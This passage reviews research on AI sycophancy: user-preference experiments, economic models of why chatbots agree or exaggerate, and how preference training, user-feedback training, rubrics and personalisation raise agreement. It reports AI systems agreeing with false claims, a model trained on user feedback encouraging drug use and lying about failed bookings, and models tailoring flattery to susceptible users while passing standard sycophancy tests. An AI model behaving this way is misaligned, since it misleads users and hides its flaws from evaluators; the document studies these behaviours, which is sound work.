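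Without a neutral chatbot or a group that got no advice, it is unclear whether agreement made people more stubborn or criticism made them more apologetic. Rathje and colleagues included a control group, who talked to a chatbot about cats and dogs. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with this group, the sycophantic chatbot made political attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and the disagreeable one made them 2.28 points less extreme. So nearly half of the gap came from the disagreement. GPT‑4o with no special instructions did not significantly increase extremity.

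Ibrahim and colleagues found something similar for personal conflicts. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral one did. These measures differ from willingness to apologise, but the results suggest that much of the effect in the *Science* paper may be due to the critical chatbot. In the three-week study, however, people with the sycophantic chatbot reported slightly lower satisfaction with their real social interactions (5.51 out of 7) than those with the neutral one (5.70).

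On economic decisions, ordinary chatbots reduced disagreement. Without a chat, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. Talking to the ordinary chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22. When dividing money with a stranger, convergence would mean that people who had leaned towards generosity gave less and those who had leaned towards keeping the money gave more. The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of this effect, but it did not leave people further apart than they would have been without a chat.

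Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82.3% expected the ordinary chatbot to push people apart. These researchers may have underestimated how much information a sycophantic answer can contain. About 38% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments went against the user's leaning, and the conversations improved people's accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. People's choices converged less when a larger share of the arguments supported the user.

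Users may also allow for sycophancy. Someone whose friend always praises their cooking can infer from faint praise that dinner went badly. Similarly, in a model described by Conlon and Schwardmann, users who correctly expect a certain amount of sycophancy can infer what the chatbot would have said without it, and only an unexpected amount misleads them. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leaning than less frequent users did, though regular users may differ in other ways.

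The conversations were short, and few people have strong feelings about most of the tasks. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may do more harm when people's identities are involved, as in politics or personal conflicts. Rathje and colleagues' results support that, because their explicitly sycophantic chatbots made users' views more extreme. The researchers traced this mostly to the chatbots' one-sided choice of facts, whereas users' enjoyment came from validation. So a chatbot could, in principle, give people much of the pleasure of validation while presenting both sides.

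### Ratings before and after the truth

None of these experiments shows whether people still like agreement once they know it was mistaken. Caprini and colleagues have registered an experiment that should show this, because half of its 800 participants know the correct answers before they rate the AI's. Some participants answer questions on English and mathematics, and others answer questions about American social groups that people often get wrong for political or social reasons.

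If a person's answer is wrong, an AI that agrees must be wrong too, so a dislike of errors can hide a liking for agreement. To separate the two, Caprini and colleagues sometimes have the AI give a different wrong answer. Suppose people give two stars to a wrong answer that repeats their own mistake, and one and a half to a wrong answer that makes another mistake. Both answers are equally wrong, so the extra half star is for agreement. If it disappears among people who already know the truth, the others liked the agreement only because they took it as a sign that they were right.

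The AI's answer is drawn at random, with fixed probabilities. When people are wrong, it agrees with them 45% of the time in one group and 25% in the other, but gives the correct answer about equally often (44% and 47%). When people are right, it agrees 75% of the time in both groups. The two groups therefore see AIs of similar accuracy but different sycophancy. The wording of the explanations is also random, so people can't be reacting to a more persuasive style in the answers that agree with them.

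Participants know that their ratings affect the AI's answers, which gives them a reason to rate according to what they want. At the end they predict how well they will do on ten more questions, which tests whether an agreeable AI has made them overconfident. The researchers also planned to measure how much people would pay for an AI that fits their ratings.

The team scheduled the experiment for May 2026 but does not seem to have published results as of early December. Its registration mentions a pilot in which the smallest effect was large, at 0.62 standard deviations, but does not give the direction of the effect. The results will also be limited to short factual questions. People may stop valuing a false answer about mathematics once they see the correct one, but still value support in a quarrel after admitting they were wrong.

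### Ratings, return visits and payment

Users give up nothing and commit to nothing by giving a high rating. The same is true when they say they intend to return, which Myra Cheng and colleagues measured, and a 13% higher score on a seven-point scale does not mean 13% more visits. Answers to Conlon and Schwardmann's question about using the same chatbot again did have a real consequence, but at most they changed the style of one later conversation lasting a few minutes.

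People's behaviour can differ from their ratings. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the objective chatbot much lower than the ordinary one, but they did not talk to it any less. They averaged 3.57 exchanges per discussion with the objective version, 3.38 with the ordinary one and 3.28 with the strongly sycophantic one, and the differences could be due to chance. In the three-week study, people with the challenging chatbot were not noticeably more likely to drop out than people with the sycophantic one. However, both studies paid their participants, and the longer one offered a $10 bonus for completing every session, so participants had a financial reason to continue that ordinary users don't have.

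Willingness to pay is even further from what these experiments measured. People may enjoy an agreeable chatbot without being willing to pay for it to agree with them, or they may pay mainly for help with work, where mistakes are expensive. Caprini and colleagues' measure would be a start, although making one payment decision at the end of a survey is different from renewing a subscription every month.

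This gap matters because the profit-maximising level of sycophancy depends on what people use and pay for, while companies often train on what people rate highly. Suppose that agreement adds half a point to the average rating but doesn't lead anyone to stay longer or pay more. A company that trains on the ratings will make its chatbot more agreeable and earn nothing extra from it. Users' tastes would be part of the cause, but the chatbot would be more sycophantic than profit alone would justify.

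## Why agreement can pay when users want accuracy

People may rate an agreeable chatbot highly, return to it and pay for it even if they don't enjoy being agreed with. Most users can't check an answer about fasting or the minimum wage, so they judge it partly by whether it sounds right. An answer tends to sound right when it fits what they already think. Someone who wants only the truth may still prefer a chatbot that agrees with them, because they take its agreement as a sign of quality.

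Users who want accuracy may value agreement only as evidence that the chatbot is reliable. This inference differs from a taste for agreement like the one Mullainathan and Shleifer assumed in newspaper readers. A user with that taste would enjoy agreement even if they knew the answer was wrong.

### Judging a source by what you already believe

Gentzkow and Shapiro worked out the inference for news outlets in *Media Bias and Reputation*, and the same reasoning applies to a chatbot. Suppose a user thinks there is a 70% chance that a higher minimum wage would reduce employment in their city, and asks a chatbot for a yes or no answer. The user thinks the chatbot is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or mediocre, meaning right 75% of the time.

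If the user is reasonable to think there is a 70% chance that yes is correct, an excellent chatbot will say yes 70% of the time. An honest but mediocre chatbot that is right 75% of the time, whether the correct answer is yes or no, will say yes 60% of the time (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.6).

| Answer | Excellent chatbot | Mediocre chatbot | Chance that the chatbot is excellent, given this answer |
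|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 70% | 60% | 54% |
| No | 30% | 40% | 43% |

So the user should think slightly better of a chatbot that agrees with them and worse of one that doesn't. They make no mistake in doing so, and they get no pleasure from the agreement.

This gives the company behind a mediocre chatbot a reason to distort its answers. When the chatbot's evidence points to no, there is a 56% chance that no is correct, but answering yes would do more for its reputation. Users who expect this distortion will give the chatbot less credit for agreeing. If the company cares only about reputation, the chatbot ends up turning a quarter of its noes into yeses. It then says yes 70% of the time, exactly as often as an excellent chatbot, so users can't learn anything about its quality from either answer. Its accuracy falls from 75% to just under 74%.

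The incentive to agree with users disappears if they always find out the truth afterwards. An excellent chatbot is never wrong, so a single error would show that this one is mediocre. The company therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct.

### How a small bias leads to misplaced trust

The user in that example has reasonable beliefs. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) consider people whose reasoning leans slightly to one side without their knowing it. Each person forms a rough view on each of a series of questions and compares it with a source's report. They never learn the true answers, so they judge the source by how closely its reports match their own views.

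In the theory, accuracy is a correlation with the truth, and bias is a correlation with one side's political position. Suppose a person's reasoning has an accuracy of 0.2 and a conservative bias of 0.1. A neutral source has an accuracy of 0.7, while a conservative source has an accuracy of 0.5 and a bias of 0.5. The neutral source's reports then have a correlation of 0.14 (0.2 × 0.7) with the person's views, while the conservative source's reports have a correlation of 0.15 (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5).

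The person believes their own reasoning is unbiased, so they attribute the whole correlation to accuracy. They divide it by 0.2 and conclude that the neutral source has an accuracy of 0.70 and the conservative one 0.75, so they choose the conservative source, which is worse. Someone with an equally small liberal bias would put the conservative source's accuracy at 0.25.

This error is larger when people know their own judgement is poor. A person whose reasoning is only 0.2 accurate expects even a perfect source to match it loosely, so they treat a slightly closer match as strong evidence that a source is accurate. If the person's accuracy were 0.4 and their bias were still 0.1, they would estimate the conservative source's accuracy at 0.625 and correctly choose the neutral one. Reading a range of sources may not help much. Gentzkow and colleagues find that people who do so can end up disagreeing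 about as much as people who see only sources on their own side.

Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot can gain trust this way from both sides. If a chatbot with an accuracy of 0.5 leaned by 0.5 towards whoever was asking, the conservative and the liberal in this example would both estimate its accuracy at 0.75.

### An experiment on readers' motives

Data on what people choose to read can't easily separate taste from inference, because both lead conservatives to conservative papers and liberals to liberal ones. In *The Demand for News*, Chopra, Haaland and Roth (2024) avoided this problem by changing what people believed about a newspaper. They used articles from the *Boston Herald*, which few of their American participants had read.

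In one experiment, researchers told participants that Congress's non-partisan budget office had estimated that a plan for a $15 minimum wage would lift 900,000 people out of poverty and reduce employment by 1.4 million jobs. The *Herald* had published one article with both figures and another with only the job losses. The researchers told a random half of the participants about the first article and the other half about the second, then offered everyone a free weekly newsletter of the *Herald*'s top articles on economic policy. They ran a second experiment the same way with a Republican healthcare plan, where the one-sided article reported that over 20 million more people would be uninsured but left out a saving of more than $100 billion.

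If people care only about accuracy, fewer should sign up after hearing about either one-sided article than after hearing about the article with both figures. If they care only about having their beliefs confirmed, more should sign up when the omission favours their own side. The results use the same baseline, people who heard about the article with both figures.

| Participants | Omission favours | Perceived accuracy (standard deviations) | Sign-ups (percentage points) |
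|---|---|---|---|
| Biden voters | Republicans | −0.90 | −8.6 |
| Biden voters | Democrats | −0.72 | −2.6 |
| Trump voters | Democrats | −0.54 | −5.2 |
| Trump voters | Republicans | −0.17 | +0.5 |

Between 16% and 19% of people signed up after hearing about the balanced articles, so the falls of 8.6 and 5.2 points are large. The other two changes could be due to chance. Fewer people signed up when the newsletter was biased against their views, but bias in their favour did not clearly attract more. Chopra and colleagues conclude that readers want both accuracy and confirmation. They estimate that readers give accuracy 41% of the weight, though the margin of error includes an even split.

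The evidence for a taste for news that favours one's own side comes mainly from the Biden voters. Trump voters thought the paper hardly less accurate when it left out the figure that helped Democrats, so they had little reason to avoid the newsletter even if they cared only about accuracy. Biden voters did think the paper less accurate when an omission favoured their own side. If their sign-ups had fallen in proportion to perceived accuracy, as they did when the omission favoured Republicans, the drop would have been about 6.9 points. The actual drop was 2.6 points, and the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval was 6.4.

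This split may not carry over to chatbots. The participants knew which figure the paper had left out, but someone who gets a one-sided answer about fasting usually doesn't know what is missing. Chatbot users may therefore penalise one-sided answers less. Many of their questions also aren't political, which could weaken their desire for confirmation.

### When users check only the answers that surprise them

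Cheng and Reshidi ask what happens when users can check answers but don't check them all. In their theory, a company advertises how well its chatbot does at something like graduate mathematics. A user asking about her diet or taxes can't tell whether the chatbot is equally good at those, and the company knows it may not be. The company gains nothing from agreement in itself, but it wants the chatbot to look as reliable as advertised.

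Suppose a user expects a diet to make no difference to her weight, with a standard deviation of 4 kg. The chatbot's evidence about diets also has a typical error of 4 kg, while a chatbot as good as advertised would have an error of 2 kg. The best estimate is an average of the user's expectation and the evidence, weighted by precision, which is one divided by the variance. In units of 4 kg, the precisions are 1 for the user's expectation, 1 for the actual chatbot and 4 for the advertised one. The evidence's share of the average is therefore 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, for the actual chatbot and 4/(1 + 4), or 0.8, for the advertised one. If the evidence points to a loss of 8 kg, the best estimate is a loss of 4 kg with the actual chatbot and would be 6.4 kg with the advertised one.

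Let t be the actual chatbot's best estimate and r(t) the answer it gives, both measured as differences from what the user expects. The answer is sycophantic if |r(t)| is less than |t| and exaggerated if |r(t)| is greater. For example, if the best estimate is 4 kg above what the user expects, an answer 5 kg above it is exaggerated.

The company fixes the rule r when it trains the chatbot, and users know the rule. It chooses the rule that makes this loss as small as possible:

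loss = D + D₀·E[c] + E[c·(r(t) − t)²] / 2v

Here c is the probability that the user checks an answer, E is an average over all answers, and v is how much the truth varies around an advertised chatbot's answers.

The first term, D, measures how much the chatbot's answers differ overall from those of the advertised one. A chatbot with weak evidence stays close to what the user expected, so an answer far from her expectation suggests a good chatbot. Suppose the user initially thinks there is a 50% chance that this is the advertised chatbot, and both kinds answer honestly. An answer that exactly matches her expectation should lower this to 44%, and an answer of 8 kg should raise it to 78%.

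The second term is the loss from being checked at all. Even when a weaker chatbot answers honestly, its answers tend to be further from the truth. A check can make it look slightly better when its answer is close, but a large miss does much more damage, so checks count against it on average. In this example D₀ is 0.29, so over many checks the odds that this is the advertised chatbot fall by about 25% per check. The third term is the extra loss from being checked after distorting an answer. It grows with the square of the distortion, so a very small distortion adds almost nothing to the loss. Cheng and Reshidi prove that complete honesty is therefore never the company's best rule, however users check.

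If the user checks every answer with the same probability c, the best rule is to multiply every estimate by a number k that is greater than 1. With the precisions above, k solves

1/k − 0.625k = 2.5c(k − 1)

The left side is what the company gains by stretching its answers a little further, and the right side is what it loses when users check them. With no checking, k is about 1.26, and the chatbot turns an estimate of 4 kg into 5.1 kg. If users check half of the answers, k is 1.14. If they check every answer, k is still 1.09, and the chatbot says 4.4 kg. These values of k correspond to negative values of s in the earlier equation for a chatbot's answer, from −0.26 to −0.09.

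Sycophancy appears only if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than unsurprising ones. The company then has a reason to give answers close to what the user expects, because she probably won't check them. This has to outweigh its reason to exaggerate, which is that answers very near her expectation make the chatbot look weak. An honest chatbot with weak evidence gives such answers 1.26 times as often as the advertised one would. If the user never checks these answers but always checks the rest, avoiding a check makes them worth 1.34 times as much as before. That exceeds 1.26, so the company shades some answers towards what she expects. If she checks the unsurprising answers more than about 19% of the time, the advantage falls below 1.26 and the theory no longer guarantees any sycophancy.

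Few people check that selectively, so this channel looks weak with these numbers. It can become much stronger when the company advertises a much higher precision. Cheng and Reshidi give an example in which the advertised chatbot's evidence gets a weight of 0.97 and the actual one's gets 0.3. By their formula, the company then loses about 33 times as much from a check as in the diet example. If the chance of a check rises from zero for unsurprising answers to only 25% for surprising ones, about 85% of answers become sycophantic. The chatbot still exaggerates the most surprising answers, because the chance of a check has levelled off at that point. More generally, wherever checking rises with surprise, a high enough advertised precision makes every answer in that range sycophantic.

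For a given advertised precision, the theory predicts sycophancy mainly on subjects where the chatbot knows something but falls well short of what is advertised, rather than on those it knows least about. If it is nearly as good as advertised, a check reveals little, so the company has no need to avoid one. If it knows almost nothing, its honest answers would all repeat what users expected and reveal how little it knows, so the company exaggerates most of them.

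The theory depends heavily on how people check, and Cheng and Reshidi have no data on this. They show that a user who only wants her estimate to be accurate should check surprising answers *less*, since those are more likely to come from a good chatbot. Checking surprising answers more makes sense if acting on them is riskier. For example, an employee may escape blame for a bad result if they followed the usual practice, but not if a chatbot persuaded them to abandon it. People may also be lazier about checking what they already believe. The assumption that users know the company's reporting rule is harder to defend.

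### Why the two theories disagree about unchecked answers

When nobody checks a weak source's answers, Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory predicts that the source will agree too much, and Cheng and Reshidi's predicts that it will exaggerate. Users reason correctly in both the minimum-wage and diet examples, but agreement raised the chatbot's reputation from 50% to 54% in the minimum-wage example and lowered it from 50% to 44% in the diet example.

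Cheng and Reshidi trace the difference to the kind of answer a source can give. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory, there are only two possible answers, and the reader already thinks one is more likely. A weak source's errors make it give the unlikely answer too often, so disagreement suggests the source is weak. In the diet example, the answer can be any number, and agreement suggests a weak source because one that is honest about its uncertainty stays near what the user expected.

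The minimum-wage example gives the opposite result if the chatbot states a probability instead of a yes or a no. An honest mediocre chatbot would put the chance of job losses at 87.5% or 44%, depending on its evidence, while an excellent one would say 100% or 0%. The mediocre one would have to exaggerate to look excellent. So if users don't check, a company concerned only with reputation would want its chatbot to lean towards agreement on yes-or-no questions and towards overstatement on numerical ones. Researchers could test for this pattern by asking commercial chatbots the same questions in both formats. Ordinary advice falls between the two formats, since a chatbot can hedge in words but users mostly come away with a yes or a no.

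### How to tell taste from inference

One way to separate the two is to see whether people still prefer agreement once they know the correct answer, as Caprini and colleagues planned to do.

Researchers could also tell users how accurate the chatbot is on the subject. In Gentzkow and colleagues' theory, people who know a source's accuracy for certain don't trust it more for sharing their bias. If users believed the accuracy figure and stopped preferring the agreeable chatbot, they had probably been treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. This test works on questions where the truth takes years to emerge.

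An easier method is to ask people both how accurate they think a chatbot is and whether they want to use it again, as Chopra and colleagues did with the newsletter. Some chatbot experiments already allow a rough version of this. The people who chose Ibrahim and colleagues' sycophantic chatbot over two others were no more likely to call its advice the most useful, which suggests a taste for agreement rather than a belief that the advice was better. In Myra Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people trusted the agreeable chatbot more, perhaps because they thought it was better or because they liked it.

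None of these tests would detect the incentive in Cheng and Reshidi's theory, because it doesn't require users to prefer agreement for any reason. Evidence for it would have to come from how users check a chatbot's answers. Researchers could record how often users check, and whether they check more often when an answer surprises them. They could then see whether chatbots are more sycophantic on subjects where checking is more selective, after allowing for how reliable each chatbot is on those subjects.

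### Whether this counts as demand or supply

Users who take agreement as a sign of quality create demand for it. They rate agreeable chatbots higher and return to them more often, which gives a company that wants their business a reason to supply agreement. If they stopped judging chatbots this way, that reward would disappear. But these users want accuracy, and they reward agreement only because they can't observe accuracy directly. In the minimum-wage example, they get slightly worse answers than an honest chatbot would give them.

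Cheng and Reshidi's channel is harder to classify. The company chooses the level of sycophancy that earns it the most, given how its customers behave, which counts as demand in the comparison with newspapers. But users could end it by checking all answers equally often, though they would have to accept some exaggeration, and the company could end it by credibly telling users how reliable the chatbot is on each subject. It therefore passes both counterfactual tests, as does OpenAI's training on thumbs-up ratings.

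The profit-maximising level of sycophancy can rise because users enjoy agreement, because they use it to judge quality, or because they check only the answers that surprise them. Telling users how accurate their chatbot is should lower that level in the last two cases, but should change it very little if users simply enjoy agreement.

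## How training and personalisation turn preferences into agreement

A rater's choice of the more flattering of two answers affects a chatbot only if a company trains a model on that choice. Before training, the company decides who the raters are and what to tell them. It then decides how much their choices count, who writes the rubrics for any AI graders, and what the finished chatbot remembers about each user. Researchers have looked for agreement with users at each of these points, though rarely with the same model or test.

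### What raters reward

People had suspected for some time that human feedback teaches models to be sycophantic. This became the standard explanation after Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for evidence in the feedback itself. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, first tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and found sycophancy in all of them. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answer.

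"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which crowdworkers choose the more helpful of two answers. GPT‑4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A regression then estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would choose an answer, with the other features equal. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of raters' choices. But no feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful answers.

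In another test, crowdworkers compared two answers to a user who stated a common misconception: one that agreed convincingly, and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to spot. The crowdworkers were judging answers to someone else's beliefs and had no internet access, so their mistakes probably came from difficulty judging accuracy rather than from enjoying agreement.

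The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 was itself trained partly on choices like these, and it made the same kind of mistake. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the agreeing answer above the helpful correction 45% of the time. This was a hard test, because each agreeing answer was the one that a similar model had scored highest out of 4,096 attempts.

Optimising for these scores had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues generated up to 32 answers to a question and kept the one with the highest score, two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured became rarer. But two kinds became more common during Claude 2's actual training, and some sycophancy preceded this stage of training. The researchers also made the reward model favour less sycophantic answers by inserting a request for truthfulness before the conversation it was scoring. Anthropic could therefore have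 trained a less sycophantic model from the same raters' choices.

### Three datasets and three ways of asking

Bhattacharjee and colleagues re-examined HH-RLHF, along with two other datasets, using their grading system, which separates warranted from unwarranted agreement. Each gap below is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

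| Dataset | Who chose | Gap, all claims | Gap, invalid moral claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, choosing as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website for comparing models | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, recruited to study diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

Much of the overall preference is for justified agreement. In HH-RLHF, for example, the gap was +14.5 for valid factual claims. The evidence of demand for sycophancy comes from pairs in which only one answer agreed with something it should have corrected. By the study's figures, raters chose that answer 58% of the time in HH-RLHF, 55% in Chatbot Arena and 50% in Community Alignment.

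Raters in all three datasets also avoided answers that wrongly challenged a valid claim, and their preference against these was slightly stronger than their preference for unwarranted agreement. A model trained on their choices might therefore learn to avoid disagreement partly because people dislike unfair criticism.

The datasets differ most on moral and interpersonal claims that the grader judged invalid. Suppose someone says they were right to humiliate a colleague in public. A company that relied on data like Chatbot Arena's would conclude that people want support in such cases, while one that relied on Community Alignment would conclude that they slightly prefer not to get it. Both would be reporting their raters' choices accurately, so the "demand" a company measures depends on how it asks.

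It is less clear which part of the way preferences are collected matters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a Chatbot Arena voter picks a personal favourite, while a Community Alignment annotator may think more about values. But the datasets also contain different questions, answers and people. Chatbot Arena has the largest share of users who seem unwilling to hear disagreement, and raters generally preferred more validation in conversations with such users. When Chatbot Arena users invited criticism of an invalid claim, the gap fell to −3.5. To isolate the effect of the instructions, researchers would have to show the same answers to similar people and vary only the instructions. This uncertainty matters less for a company's responsibility, because the company chooses the raters, questions and instructions together.

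In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) guess that people who rate answers to their own questions may favour agreement because they share any misconceptions in those questions. Independent raters would share them less often. If this is right, companies could reduce sycophancy by having different people write the questions and rate the answers, but nobody has tested it.

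Bhattacharjee and colleagues work at Meta, which makes chatbots and has an interest in whether companies or users are blamed for sycophancy. Three of them also helped create Community Alignment, which did best in the study. But their finding that users' tastes matter less than people thought puts more responsibility on companies like Meta. An AI model did the grading, and two other AI graders found gaps in the same direction.

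### How training magnifies a small preference

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these datasets, so their gaps don't show how sycophantic one would become. Shapira and colleagues worked out the theory of that step. In the simplest case, all agreeing answers get the same score from the reward model and all corrections get another. Then

odds of agreement after training = odds before × e^(βg)

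Here g is how much higher agreement scores than correction, and β is how strongly the company trains the model to raise its score rather than stay close to its earlier behaviour. If agreement scores lower, g is negative and the same training makes the model less sycophantic.

Suppose a model agrees with 30% of users' false claims before this stage. The 58%, 55% and 50% choice rates above correspond to a g of about 0.32, 0.21 and 0.02. The formula then gives these rates of agreement:

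| Source of ratings | Gentle training (β = 1) | Harder training (β = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 37% | 68% |
| Chatbot Arena | 35% | 56% |
| Community Alignment | 30% | 32% |

These figures are illustrations, since the values of β are arbitrary and the calculation assumes the answers differ only in agreement. But they show how much training can magnify a slight preference. The preferences of the same HH-RLHF raters lead to a rate of 37% or 68%, depending on how hard the company trains the model.

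Real reward models favour agreement on only some questions. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring answer from a larger set increased sycophancy on those questions and reduced it on the others. The overall effect on a chatbot therefore depends partly on which kind of question its users ask.

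A few strong objections can also outweigh many mild preferences. If agreement wins nine comparisons out of ten with 55% of the vote but gets only 5% in the tenth, its average score is lower than that of correction. A company could use this by collecting more ratings from people who can recognise a serious error.

It could also subtract points whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, which in the simple case equals g. For the HH-RLHF example, a penalty of 0.32 points would hold the rate at 30% without changing the raters. They did not test their version, but they cite earlier experiments in which a similar penalty worked. Agreement is hard to detect reliably, because a model can learn to agree in ways that the detector misses.

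### Training directly on users' reactions

Companies can also train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from their own users, as OpenAI did for its April 2025 update to GPT‑4o. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains that this is attractive because the ratings are free, happier users tend to use the product more, and the model can adapt to each user. A model usually has no information about a paid rater, so it can only learn what pleases raters on average. But users reveal a good deal about themselves in conversation, which lets the model learn what pleases people like them.

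The researchers trained a small Meta model, Llama 3 8B, on ratings from simulated users played by other AI models. In one setting, users told an AI therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave a thumbs-up if it encouraged them. In another, users rewarded the model for agreeing with their politics. Within a few rounds of training, the model encouraged the harmful behaviour, and it eventually agreed with even the most extreme political views.

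Williams and colleagues programmed these users to reward agreement, so the experiment can't show how many real users would. They also tried making most of the therapy users reward good advice. When only 2% rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise those users from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

A chatbot can give each group of users what that group rewards, so the average user's preference is a poor guide to what training will produce. Companies may also fail to notice the bad behaviour, because the models in this experiment scored about the same as before on standard tests of sycophancy, even when all the users had rewarded it. When only 2% of users had, the scores did not change at all.

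Common remedies were unreliable. Mixing in safety examples did little, even when they made up three-quarters of the training data. Using another AI model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings, but where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, this filtering instead taught it to talk users out of booking. The results held for models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards.

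### Rubrics that reward agreement by accident

If AI models rather than people grade the answers, human raters' preferences no longer affect training directly. But someone still has to write the grading rubric, and a rubric can reward agreement without mentioning it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values from a study of real conversations with AI and picked 20 that seemed especially likely to make a grader favour sycophantic answers. They asked Anthropic's Claude Opus to write a rubric for each one, with no mention of sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded answers that "validate their views". The social harmony rubric included an instruction for graders to "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For comparison, each value also had a rubric that rewarded its opposite.

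The researchers used these rubrics to train copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model. After 1,000 steps, the copies trained on supportive values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, and those trained on the opposite values did so 36.9% of the time, an average difference of 2.95 percentage points. The difference was about six points for supportiveness alone. A neutral rubric produced a rate of 37.9%, so emphasising supportive values added only about two points to the neutral rate. The average difference nearly doubled in the second half of training, though, and was still growing at the end.

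Larger models might react more or less strongly, and the researchers chose the values to make an effect likely. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. So the test shows that a company can create sycophancy by asking for something that sounds harmless, but it doesn't show how often companies do this. The experiment changed the company's instructions, and no rater preferred agreement at any point. The person who asked for "supportiveness" may never have read the resulting rubric.

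### Agreement from data that contains almost none

An even less visible accident can happen when a company uses AI models to write the preference data. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found one in OLMo 3 7B, a small model whose developers publish its training data and a copy of the model from each training stage. They asked it 1,000 factual questions that it could answer correctly, then pushed back with lines like "Are you sure?" The model switched to a wrong answer 12% of the time before preference training and 32% of the time afterwards.

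In about half of the preference data, a large model, Qwen3‑32B, wrote all the preferred answers, and a tiny one, Qwen3‑0.6B, wrote all the rejected ones. The developers didn't ask anyone to compare the answers, which made this an inexpensive way to teach a model the difference between good and bad ones. But the large model also gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often as the tiny one, and OLMo learned this tendency too. OLMo gave in 35% of the time when trained on this half alone, and 0.6% of the time when Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the tiny model's answers were preferred.

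A company inspecting the data would have found nothing wrong. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones did (5.9% against 6.4%). When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time. Only 4% of the examples were conversations with more than one turn, so the data contained hardly any examples of a user pushing back. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce the sycophancy.

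The contrast between the two models caused the increase. Training OLMo to imitate the preferred answers, without the rejected ones, produced less than half the increase. So did training on the other half of the data, for which GPT‑4.1 had picked the better and worse answers from a pool of 23 models. If the developers had known about the problem, they could have avoided much of it with some loss of convenience. Swapping the labels is not a realistic alternative, because it teaches the model to prefer worse answers.

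This complicates the finding by Yang and colleagues that most sycophancy was present before preference training. On this test, sycophancy more than doubled during preference training in OLMo 3 but fell slightly in another open model, Tülu 3. Tülu's developers had drawn their answers from a pool of models. When Blank and colleagues replaced these with answers from the two Qwen models, preference training more than doubled Tülu's sycophancy too. Whether preference training adds sycophancy therefore seems to depend on how developers make the preference pairs. These results come only from models with seven or eight billion parameters and one kind of factual test. They also don't show how Qwen3‑32B became sycophantic, and human raters may have contributed to that.

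### What the chatbot remembers

Without further training, personalisation can change how often a chatbot agrees with its user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models the same 3,298 messages, each written in the voice of an invented person and designed to elicit unwarranted agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that person directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points, from about 22% to 29%. Using someone else's profile instead made little difference. When a long conversation about maths and science separated the profile from the message, the increase was only 3.9 points.

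The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT‑4o Mini. Every model received the same profiles and messages, so the difference must come from how the companies built them. These results don't show whether Anthropic trained its model to resist profiles or the resistance was a by-product of something else.

The invented people state their preferences more clearly than real users do, which probably exaggerates the effect. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Here too, profiles built from a user's history had the largest effect, increasing overly affirmative responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro by 45%. In the Meta test, the same model's rate rose by only two or three points, but it was already close to 48% without a profile. Both studies found an increase, but its size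 evidently depends a great deal on the test.

Giving a model a user's profile makes it more sycophantic than giving it excerpts from past conversations does. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) scored answers for resistance to sycophancy on a five-point scale. Adding a profile lowered the score by 2.08 points, and adding excerpts from past conversations lowered it by 0.56. When the researchers reversed the preference stated in the profile, 94.8% of the answers reversed too. In the equation for a chatbot's answer, these models had a high s, because users with opposite preferences usually got opposite answers. However, the grader counted any drift towards the user's preference as sycophancy, and some of that drift may have been reasonable advice for that person.

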